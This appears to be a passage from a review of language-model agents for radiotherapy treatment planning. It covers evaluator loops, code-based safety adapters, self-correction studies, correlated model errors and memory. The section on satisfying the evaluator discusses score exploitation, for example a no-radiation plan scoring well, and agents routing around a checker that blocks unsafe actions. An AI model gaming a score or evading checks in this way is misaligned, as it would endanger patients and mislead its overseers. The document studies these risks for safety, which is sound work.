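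*Expanding GPT-RadPlan*, a conference abstract by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a successor to the system in which agents choose their own tools, using detailed image analysis for complicated cases and a quick DVH check for simpler ones. It gives no figures. The agent has to classify a case as simple before it looks at the images, so it could skip the only input that would have shown the plan's fault.

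### An evaluator that reports what code found

In *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an evaluator they built at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, in which code computes the numbers and the language model only has to explain them. It judges finished plans and does not guide a planner. They report 614 plans from clinical trials, covering tumours of the head and neck, prostate, breast and lung. But the counts for the four sites add up to 623, and the reference library (579) and test set (62) add up to 641.

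The system divides each dose figure by its limit in the protocol and multiplies by 100, so a value above 100 means the plan breaks that limit. It combines these values into a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. The plan's score is the percentile rank of that mean among the means of earlier plans under the same protocol. LLaMA-4, an open model from Meta, then calls two tools. One retrieves similar past plans and estimates the percentile from them, and the other lists every limit the plan breaks. The model then writes a short summary of both results.

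For all 62 test plans, the summary exactly matched the tools' output on three versions of the percentile estimate and on the list of broken limits. This shows that the model called the right tools and copied their output without inventing or dropping anything, which matters because a made-up number in a fluent summary is hard to spot. With only 62 plans, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The agreement also doesn't show that the tools are right. No clinician rated the plans or the summaries, and Cui and colleagues leave that to future work.

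The tools also have weaknesses. The retrieval tool placed every test plan within 5 percentile points of its true rank when it used the single most similar plan, but Cui and colleagues had tuned the retrieval on those same test plans. The percentile is also just the rank of a plan's geometric mean, which code could look up directly. Because the tool starts by selecting the past plans with the closest geometric means, a close match is nearly guaranteed.

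A geometric mean can mask a single large violation, although Cui and colleagues argue that it keeps low values from doing so. A plan that uses 50% of three limits and 130% of a fourth has a geometric mean of 63.5, which is better than the 70 of a plan that uses 70% of all four and breaks none. An organ that gets no dose distorts the score even more. The system replaces a zero with 0.000001, so a plan with values of 50, 50, 130 and zero scores below 1. In support of the method, Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar score correlated strongly with physicians' ratings. Their system also lists the broken limit separately, so a physician who reads the whole summary would see it.

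The list has a bigger gap, because the dose figures the paper gives for its nine protocols all concern healthy tissue and none sets a requirement for the target. A plan that delivered no radiation would break no limit and get an excellent score if it were judged by those figures alone.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Cui and colleagues gave their model correct results to pass on. A checker also has to notice when a result it receives is wrong. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests this on calculations in medical physics. A program generates a problem, such as how long a beam must stay on to deliver a given dose, and computes the answer from published protocols. It then gives the model a colleague's solution to check. The model sees the inputs and every step of the solution in a worksheet check, but only the inputs and the final number in a result check. Half of the solutions are correct,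 and the other half each contain one planted error. Code, rather than another model, grades the replies.

Nusrat tested 12 models without tools. Each model did 300 worksheet checks and 300 result checks, except the two most expensive, which did half as many. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Worksheet: errors caught | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors caught | Result only: false alarms |
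|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats with at most 4% false alarms. But most of the errors were large. More than half changed the answer by over 20%, and a simple rule that flags any result outside the usual range, without any calculation, caught 37% of the errors. None of the five models with public weights was among the best checkers, which matters to hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers. However, Nusrat left out some stronger open models because of cost.

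False alarms would matter much more in a clinic than in a test where half the answers are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations contain an error. At the rates in the result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would flag 99 of the wrong ones and about 1,060 of the correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. Physicists might well stop taking the alarms seriously. Acting on the false ones could be worse, because in all 16 of that model's false alarms in the result checks, the correction it proposed was itself wrong.

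Nusrat followed up on an error that several models had missed, the omission of a distance correction factor. A beam weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and in these problems the machine's output applies to a point slightly farther away than the isocentre. Leaving out the factor gives the patient 3.0 to 6.5% too much dose. Nusrat built 20 worksheets that omitted both the factor and the step that computes it. Every remaining number followed correctly from the formulas shown. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught the omission in all 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 of the worksheets, gpt-oss-120b 18 and GPT-6 Luna 16, though GPT-6 Luna had applied the factor in 17 of its own 20 calculations.

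Even a strong model could misjudge answers when it saw only the final result. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of the 20 wrong answers and rejected 6 of 20 correct ones, although it had used the factor in every calculation of its own. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such failures occur but cannot be used to estimate how often.

Plan evaluators are probably also weak at detecting omissions. If an organ is missing from both the DVH table and the protocol, nothing in GPT-RadPlan's prompt would lead the evaluator to check for it.

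MedPhysBench contains no dose images, DVHs or treatment plans. Its problems supply correct inputs, whereas real accidents have also come from entering wrong data. Physicists have yet to review the answers or take the test themselves, and Nusrat found after the runs that some shielding problems depart from the report they are meant to follow. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can check a calculation when given all the information it needs. Judging a plan also requires finding the relevant numbers and deciding which trade-offs are acceptable.

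### Letting code decide

*Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, an agent in which code decides whether a plan passes. (The lead author is a different Nusrat.) SAGE runs two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on a Detroit hospital's own computers. It sets the priorities of a fixed list of dose objectives in Eclipse. Every priority starts at 1, and SAGE goes through ten iterations for each patient. At each iteration, code calculates whether the plan meets each goal of the protocol and gives the model the results as text. The model receives no images.

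The model replies in JSON, a format that programs can read, with its assessment of each goal, its new priorities, its reasons and its confidence. Code called the action adapter checks the reply before anything reaches Eclipse. It rejects a reply that is not valid JSON, a priority outside the permitted range of 1 to 200, or a change to an objective that does not exist. Objectives that the model leaves out keep their current priority. The model's assessment of whether the plan meets a goal is logged but does not affect the official result, so a hallucinated pass cannot count.

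The adapter checks whether an instruction is well formed, but a well-formed instruction can still be bad. For example, giving the penile bulb a priority of 200 and the target a priority of 1 would satisfy all three rules.

A computed check also protects patients only if the program acts on the result. SAGE's prompt requires at least 95% of the target to receive 58.5 Gy, but the researchers exported whatever plan existed after the tenth iteration. Three of the four versions of the agent each produced one plan out of 17 that did not reach acceptable coverage. For the smaller model without memory, coverage averaged 95.0% of the target, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. If the other 16 plans had similar coverage to one another, the failed one covered only about a third of the target. Code could have detected that failure, and one more rule could have stopped the export and sent the case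 to a person.

Such a rule could not require a plan to meet every goal, because the protocol allows less than 1% of the bladder to receive 60 Gy and the clinical plans averaged 6.7%. Nusrat and colleagues therefore also counted a missed goal as acceptable if the patient's clinical plan had missed it too. That works in a study of past patients, but a new patient has no clinical plan to compare with. A clinic would have to decide in advance which goals a plan must meet and how far it may miss the others.

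Nusrat and colleagues did not systematically log how often the adapter rejected a reply. Every session completed its ten iterations, but a rejected change never reaches Eclipse, so some of those iterations may have changed little or nothing. Without a count of rejections, it is also harder to compare the models. If the smaller one did worse, the cause could be poor judgement about doses or trouble writing valid JSON, which would need different remedies. Counting rejections would take little effort, and a rise after a software update would be an early warning that something had changed.

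### A critic and a single route to the software

Maniscalco and colleagues' platform divides the work among seven agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ordinary code calls the agents in a fixed order, and each can use only the tools its job requires.

| Agent | Job | Tool access |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Bootstrap | Finds the clinical goals and earlier experience at the start | Reads the plan and memory |
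| DVH Analysis | Compares the DVH with each goal | None |
| Image Analysis | Describes the anatomy, then hot and cold spots | None |
| Planning | Proposes changes, with expected effects and risks | None |
| Critic | Reviews the proposed changes | None |
| Tool Execution | Checks each command and sends it | Sends commands to the planning system |
| Memory Consolidation | Stores lessons after calibration cases | Reads and writes memory |

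The DVH agent first works from a dose that a separate neural network predicts for the patient. From the second iteration, it also receives the DVHs of the current and previous plans and reports what has become worse. The image agent receives plain CT slices at first and dose overlays later. Both agents send their findings to the planning agent, which must state the expected effect of each change before it lists the commands.

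The critic then returns one of three verdicts. It rejects a proposal that breaks certain safety rules, for example by removing the objective for target coverage or by setting a minimum dose for an organ at risk, which would direct the optimiser to irradiate healthy tissue. The planning agent gets the reasons and has to revise the proposal within the same iteration. If the problems are less serious, such as badly unbalanced priorities or a setting outside its usual range, the critic approves the proposal with warnings, which stay on record for later iterations. Otherwise it approves the proposal without warnings.

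The planning agent cannot change a plan directly, because only the Tool Execution agent can send commands to the planning system. The Tool Execution agent takes commands one at a time and checks that each matches the reason the planning agent gave. The agents carried out an average of 12.7 actions per iteration, so a human supervisor could easily miss a single careless one.

A language model, rather than code, applies the critic's rules, so it can overlook a violation. It may also miss the planning agent's mistakes, because both use the same model. Several of the rules need no judgement, so code could check them. For example, code can detect a minimum-dose objective on an organ at risk from the objective's type and the structure's category. It could also confirm that the commands sent are the ones the critic approved. SAGE's adapter already checks priorities in code and rejects out-of-range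 values, which the Dallas critic might only warn about.

Rules about commands also miss harm that no single command reveals. The critic forbids removing the coverage objective, but lowering its priority until it hardly counts would have much the same effect and might draw only a warning. More fundamentally, the critic reviews a change before the optimiser runs, so it cannot know what dose will result. If the dose gets worse, the DVH agent can report it in the next iteration. After the fifth and last iteration, code updates the scores, but no agent examines the final plan. No agent has the authority to accept or reject it either, so the physician who opens the plan is the first to judge it as a whole.

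## Whether a model can check its own work

In GPT-RadPlan and the Dallas platform, the same model proposes changes and reviews the work. This assumes that a model can catch its own mistakes on a second look. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly on puzzles, mathematics and exam questions. The results depend heavily on the task and on whether the mistake was a slip or a misunderstanding that persists on review.

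### Why judging may be easier than producing

The usual argument for having a model check its answers is that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. A Sudoku that took an hour to solve, for example, takes a minute to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models on nine kinds of task. Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with questions of fact or specialist knowledge, because a model needs much the same knowledge to check those answers as to produce them.

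Some judgements about a treatment plan are easier than planning, and others are about as hard. Once the software has calculated the dose, it is trivial to see whether less than 34% of the rectum gets more than 31 Gy, and much harder to find weights that achieve it. A hot spot is also easier to see than to remove. The easiest judgements are largely ones that code could make. But to judge whether the rectum could have received 5 Gy less without making the dose to the target worse, an evaluator needs some idea of the plan that would do it, and finding that plan is the planner's job.

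### How false approvals add up

Suppose 10 of every 100 plans are bad, and two evaluators each accept every good plan. The first misses 20% of the bad plans, so it approves 2 of them. The second shares the planner's misreading of the dose table and misses 70%, so it approves 7. Both might do equally well on a test in which the faulty plans came from a different planner.

Those figures are for a single check, and a loop gives the evaluator another chance to be wrong after every rejection. If every plan for a patient is bad, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of approving a bad plan each time, the chance that it rejects five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of a false approval, which rises to 65% with ten checks. GPT-RadPlan typically needed 3 to 6 iterations, so five checks is realistic.

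The 41% figure assumes that the evaluator's five checks are independent. If the evaluator always accepts one kind of bad plan, which makes up 10% of bad plans, and always rejects the rest, the figure stays at 10% however many times it checks. The true figure is probably between the two, because the plan changes a little at each iteration and a model's replies can vary. Requiring two approvals in a row would cut the 10% to 1% if the checks were independent, but would not help if the evaluator always accepted the same kind of bad plan. A developer could test how independent the checks are by giving the evaluator the same bad plans many times.

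Lu and colleagues combine the two roles' error rates in a measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before checking. In the example, the planner gets 90% of plans right. If it makes a new plan after every rejection, the evaluator that misses 20% of bad plans accepts 90 good plans for every 2 bad ones, so 97.8% of accepted plans are good, a gain of 7.8 points. With the evaluator that misses 70%, the gain is only 2.8 points.

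The gain also depends on the patient, which an average over all patients would not show. If 80% of the planner's attempts at a difficult case are bad, the better evaluator accepts 16 bad plans for every 20 good ones, so 44% of the plans it accepts are bad.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers and answered again without new information. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in these questions often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

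Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the true answers to stop the loop once the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one. A planning loop doesn't have the true answers, so it has to rely on the evaluator's verdict.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 worked solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 53% of the time. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told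 a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five tasks. If the same holds for planning, telling the planner which limit a plan breaks would help much more than asking it to check the plan again.

Newer models are better at checking their own work, but not on every task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on several kinds of task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). On logical formulas, where a model can check its answer against stated conditions, a review removed 66% of the errors on average. On other tasks, the models also changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows the share of all answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong for two of the models.

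| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: wrong to right | Claude Haiku 4.5: right to wrong | Gemini Pro: wrong to right | Gemini Pro: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 17.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert exam questions | 11.0% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

(The Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the first three tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam questions.)

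On the exam questions, Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point, but one answer in five changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of the gains may also come from the extra computing alone. Huang and colleagues found that models that debated one another's answers did worse than a majority vote over the same number of separate answers (83.0% against 88.2%). Stav and colleagues did not make that comparison.

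Stronger models may gain less from a separate self-check because they already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

Nusrat's follow-up test on the missing distance correction gives the most worrying result for a planner that checks itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. When given 20 results with the same omission to check, it accepted them all. It also rejected 19 of 20 correct results, each time proposing a figure that lacked the correction. The same model had missed only about 1% of the errors in the main test, so a good average on planted errors can hide a complete failure to catch an error that the model makes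 itself. More reasoning didn't solve the problem, as the model still left the correction out of 14 of 20 calculations at a high effort setting.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output of the same quality. It is hard to measure because a model may also rate its own answers higher when they are better. Researchers therefore need an independent standard of quality, such as human ratings. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that earlier work found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

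Self-preference varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) reports that, compared with other judges, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% and others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. Among models that can judge images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every one tested, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. Most of the Qwen-based models also favoured one another, so switching to another model from the same family may not remove the bias.

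Much of this research concerns writing, and a dose distribution has no writing style. GPT-RadPlan's evaluator sees images and numbers from an optimiser, so there is little it could recognise as its own. The risk is greater for the Dallas critic because it reviews proposals that the same model wrote, including the planning agent's descriptions of the effect it expects from each change.

The findings of Lu and colleagues probably apply more widely, because they used tasks with known answers and so could count false acceptances directly. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. False acceptances were also more common when the judge's and solver's written solutions were more similar. The study doesn't show whether the judges favoured familiar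 reasoning or shared the misunderstanding behind it. This distinction matters to developers, though not to patients, because hiding the solver's reasoning from the judge might remove favouritism but would not correct a shared misunderstanding.

### When different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the value of using another company's model as evaluator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

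One study used one model's answers as the standard for grading another's. The grading model marked wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own wrong answers, so it overrated weaker models. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster, human or model, wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

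It may be possible to choose models that fail together less often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how much space a program saves when it compresses their texts together. They then used other tests to measure how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs but still above chance. Differences in what the texts meant, rather than how they were built, had almost no effect on their own. Two evaluators that word their feedback very differently may therefore still miss the same fault.

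If two evaluators each miss 20% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they always miss the same plans, adding the second evaluator leaves the figure at 20%. Requiring both to approve a plan can also mean rejecting more good ones. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, together they could reject up to 20%.

### Satisfying the evaluator without improving the plan

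A loop that runs until the evaluator approves will favour whatever the evaluator approves of, so it can drift towards plans that merely look good, without any intention to deceive, where the evaluator's criteria differ from real quality. The homogeneity index in GPT-RadPlan's scoring is an example. Suppose the prescription is 70.2 Gy and the optimiser holds D95 there. In one plan, the hottest 5% of the target gets at least 73 Gy and the coldest point gets 66 Gy. In another, those doses are 72 Gy and 60 Gy. The index improves from 4.0 to 2.6 because it ignores the coldest 5% of the target. An evaluator that had flagged uneven dose and relied on the index would wrongly conclude that the planner had fixed the problem.

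A planner can also respond to criticism by making changes that don't help. One of Stav and colleagues' tasks was a word game in which the model gives a one-word clue. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell slightly. An evaluator that always finds something to criticise could similarly cause a planner to keep revising its plan without improving it.

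The risk is clearest when an agent has a single score to maximise. Ferrante, Carosi and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Multimodal Models into Action Models for Radiotherapy*, had GPT-4V choose up to five beam angles for prostate plans. After each attempt, simulation software calculated the dose, and the agent received one number and an instruction to raise it. With the constants they used, the printed formula is

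score = Σ exp(−(100 − target dose)²) − Σ (organ dose above its limit)

The target should get 100 Gy. A part of the target that gets exactly that adds 1 to the score, while one that gets 99 Gy adds 0.37, 97 Gy about 0.0001, and 50 Gy effectively nothing. Once a part is a few gray short, lowering its dose much further barely changes the score, but every extra gray to an organ above its limit subtracts a full point. Taken literally, the formula gives a plan with no radiation a score of about zero. That is higher than the average scores of GPT-4V's plans (−212), a conventional learning agent's plans (−259), and random plans (−294).

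The agent could choose only the number of beams and their angles, so it presumably couldn't exploit a flaw in the score, and Ferrante and colleagues do not report that it tried. But their statistical comparison used the same score that the agent was told to maximise, so it couldn't reveal such a flaw. They also show dose maps and dose-volume histograms, which are better evidence. A developer can reduce the problem by judging the final plans partly on measures that the loop never used.

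Blocking bad actions one at a time may not help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carry out transactions. A checker blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn that the result comes from one study and needs replication. The Dallas critic's rules about commands leave a similar gap.

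### What could make the second look more reliable

Checking with outside feedback has the best support. A dose calculation gives the planner facts that it could not have worked out by thinking again. In the treatment-planning example that Ferrante and colleagues show, the score rose from −300 to −180 after the agent received feedback. However, they did not compare GPT-4V with and without feedback across all their plans, so its lead over random angles may partly reflect what it already knew about prostate treatment. Miao and colleagues compared role arrangements and found that a planner with calculated results did well without an evaluator, which also suggests that these results account for much of the performance. But calculated doses don't correct a wrong outline or a misread instruction, and someone still has to decide whether the dose is acceptable.

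Using a different model as evaluator also has reasonable support, though mostly from other fields. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the checker came from another model family, and the smallest when a model checked itself. Their models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the checkers gave verdicts without feedback that the solver could use to revise. The studies of GPT-RadPlan and the Dallas platform, and the comparison by Miao and colleagues, didn't use a different model as evaluator, so they can't show what one would add to a treatment plan. The evaluator would also have to be capable, because a weak model that makes independent errors may still miss more than a strong model that shares some of the planner's errors.

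Fresh context means giving the evaluator the work without the conversation that produced it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. It defined a model's "blind spot" as the relative drop in its correction rate when the error was in its own answer, so a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the ability to correct their own errors but did not use it.

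The benefit was much smaller for mistakes that the models had actually made. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *RiddleBench* (2025) found a larger difference with one reasoning model, QwQ 32B, which flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1% of another model's, though the two sets may have contained different kinds of error. GPT-RadPlan's printed evaluator prompt already leaves out the planner's reasoning, so presenting the plan as someone else's may add little. Researchers could test the effect on real plans in the Dallas platform by giving the critic the same faulty commands with and without the planning agent's explanations.

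Calibrated confidence ratings would help people decide which plans need their attention. A model is calibrated if, of the plans it rates as 90% likely to be acceptable, about 90% are. The evidence for this approach is thinner. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists confidence-aware checking among the methods that improve self-correction, but gives no figures for it. Confidence ratings are also unlikely to reveal a misunderstanding that the model doesn't detect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stated outright in several of its answers on the missing distance correction that no correction was needed. The Detroit system, SAGE, already prompts its model for a confidence rating with every reply, so its developers could compare those ratings with how well the plans met their goals.

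## Context and memory: learning from earlier plans and mistakes

Using a language model does not change its trained parameters (the numbers inside the network), so the model can use earlier plans only if the surrounding program includes them in its context, the text and images it receives with a request. Papers on planning agents nevertheless often describe these systems as learning. They use "learning" for four different things, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

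### Four things called learning

A program can put finished plans from other patients into the prompt as examples. With intra-case memory, it shows the model a record of earlier attempts on the same patient. With cross-case memory, it stores plans or lessons from earlier patients and retrieves them for new ones. Unlike retraining, none of these methods changes the model's parameters.

| Kind | What goes in | When it comes out | Systems |
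|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plans | DVHs and settings of approved plans | When someone replaces them | GPT-RadPlan |
| Intra-case memory | Settings tried, resulting doses, feedback | After a few more attempts, or when the patient's plan is finished | GPT-RadPlan, SAGE, the zero-shot agent |
| Cross-case memory | Past plans or written lessons | No stated rule in the Dallas platform | Dallas platform, GPT-Plan |
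| Retraining | Example requests with corrected answers | Only with more training, or by dropping the whole update | San Diego proton system |

Some systems combine several of these approaches. In the Dallas platform, the planning agent keeps its conversation history for the whole session, while the other agents start afresh at each iteration. The platform also retrieves lessons from earlier patients and calls a dose-prediction network, which Maniscalco and colleagues trained on data from 700 patients.

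A wrong entry in intra-case memory can spoil one patient's plan, but a bad reference plan, a false lesson or a faulty training example can affect every later patient until someone notices.

### Examples in the prompt

GPT-RadPlan gives the model three reference plans that show which weights produced which DVH. Liu and colleagues did not run the system without these examples, so their study cannot show how much the examples contribute. Ding and colleagues describe a cervical cancer study with the same problem. Its prompts contained five training cases and an account of how physicists reason, and the resulting plans had better conformity and homogeneity than manual plans. But the study did not compare them with plans the same model made without the five cases.

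Abrar, Jia and Chi (2026), in *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, did compare GPT-4o's planning with and without examples from earlier plans. The examples came from another AI agent, which had learned to adjust prostate plans by trial and error on a single patient. They put the final settings from 20 of that agent's successful plans into GPT-4o's prompt. The prompt listed the 20 values of each setting separately, without showing which ones belonged to the same patient, so that GPT-4o could not copy a whole configuration. A control version had the same instructions but no list. Plans scored one point for each criterion they met, and a run ended when a plan met every criterion or after 20 steps.

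| Test (10 runs each) | Maximum score | Starting score | Final score without list | Final score with list | Steps without list | Steps with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, 7 beams | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| Prostate, 180 beams | 15 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Liver, 7 beams | 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |

Without the list, GPT-4o tended to raise all the weights together, often to around a billion. This does little to settle a trade-off, which depends on their relative sizes. With the list, it gave the target a weight of about 10 to 100 and the organs weights between 0.01 and 1.

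The benefit is large, but it is less clear how much the language model contributed. The simpler prostate plans needed only two steps, so most of the benefit may have come from the stored values. A short script that started from the median of each list might have done as well, but Abrar and colleagues did not test one. All the liver runs used the same patient with different starting settings, so they show that the starting point hardly mattered for that patient, but not that settings from prostate plans suit liver patients in general. Every test also used the same in-house optimiser, so the values might not work in other planning software.

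The examples also have to come from patients with anatomy similar to the new patient's. If the rectum lies well away from the target in all three of GPT-RadPlan's reference plans, they offer little guidance for a patient whose rectum overlaps the target. Liu and colleagues suggest retrieving the most similar plans from a database instead, as GPT-Plan already does. This would help with unusual anatomy, but clinics sometimes approve mediocre plans, and a search for similar anatomy would retrieve those too.

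### Remembering earlier attempts

GPT-RadPlan's memory keeps only the most recent planning attempts for each patient. Liu and colleagues describe this limit as a way to filter out redundant information, but it selects attempts only by age, so it would drop an instructive early failure and keep two nearly identical recent attempts.

The paper concludes that the system has exceptional abilities to learn from its past mistakes. Its evidence is two example runs in which the plan improves from one iteration to the next, but feedback on the latest plan could produce the same improvement without any memory. Rerunning the system on the 30 patients with its memory switched off would have tested the claim.

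Nusrat and colleagues ran such a test with SAGE, the Detroit agent that sets priorities in Eclipse. They planned treatments for 17 prostate patients with its small model (8 billion parameters) and its large one (70 billion), each with and without memory. The model always received the current plan's priorities and results. With memory, it also received up to three previous attempts on the same patient, including the priorities it had changed, the resulting doses and the goals the plan had failed or nearly failed to meet. The program emptied the memory before each new patient. Everything else, including the beams, stayed the same.

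The table gives the averages for the six measures that they had chosen in advance for statistical testing.

| Share of the structure receiving at least the stated dose | Protocol limit | Small model | Small, with memory | Large model | Large, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 58.5 Gy | over 95% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Rectum, 20 Gy | under 85% | 74.3% | 72.1% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
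| Rectum, 60 Gy | under 1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Bladder, 40 Gy | under 50% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Bladder, 60 Gy | under 1% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Penile bulb, 22 Gy | under 50% | 42.7% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 39.9% |

Nusrat and colleagues measured the effect of memory by averaging the changes it made in the two models for each patient, then testing whether the result differed from zero. Only the penile bulb improved significantly. Its average was already within the limit without memory, so they call the clinical relevance uncertain. Memory had no significant effect on the rectum or bladder, which matter more.

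Averaging the two models could hide an effect that differs between them. With memory, the small model's averages improved on all six measures. The large model's average for the rectum at 20 Gy worsened by 8.5 points, and both of its bladder figures worsened slightly. Memory might help a weak model and distract a stronger one. The difference might also be chance, because the models' replies vary from run to run. The researchers made each plan only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change if the plans were made again.

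Model size had no significant effect either, but 17 patients are too few to show that the two models are equally good. The large model's average for the rectum at 20 Gy was 10.8 points lower than the small model's without memory, but almost the same with it. The small model took a median of 19 to 26 minutes for ten iterations, compared with 45 for the large one. Prostate plans are fairly simple, so memory and model size might matter more in the head and neck, where an agent has more trade-offs to explore.

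*Large Language Model Agents for Automated Radiotherapy Planning* (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract from the same group, reports much more favourable results. It tested agents on 18 prostate cases under the same protocol, also with access to three previous attempts. Plans made with memory scored 11.8% higher, and the large model scored 16.4% higher than the small one. The score combined target coverage, conformity and organ doses. Such a score can capture several gains that are too small to be significant individually, but it can also hide a worse result for one organ behind a better result for another. The 2026 paper deserves more weight because it reports each measure separately. Its result also fits the comparison by Miao and colleagues, in which a planner working alone did about equally well with three different kinds of memory.

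SAGE's memory is also short for a run of ten iterations. By the tenth, the model's context no longer includes the first six attempts, so it may retry a setting that already failed or lose track of its best plan. In the Dallas study, 53.3% of cases had reached their best score by the second of five iterations. If SAGE's runs are similar, the best attempt will often have dropped out of memory long before the end. A version of SAGE for single-session radiosurgery has the same limit, according to *OpenGray* (2026), so a problem the model noted early can be missing from its context when the run ends.

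This should be easy to fix. Ordinary code could keep a table with one row per attempt, listing the priorities and the result for each goal, and always include the best plan so far. Ten rows of numbers would fit in the prompt. SAGE's test compared three attempts with none, so it does not show whether the full history would work better.

### Lessons from earlier patients

The Dallas platform carries written lessons from one patient to the next. Maniscalco and colleagues filled its knowledge base using 20 patients outside the evaluation (seven with brain tumours, six with lung and seven with prostate). For each patient, the platform made a plan with access to the clinical plan, compared its decisions with that plan and wrote down the lessons. The Memory Consolidation agent then went through all the cases again, with instructions to look for patterns that would apply to other patients. The lessons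 cover which strategies worked, how priorities affected the dose and which trade-offs came with particular anatomy.

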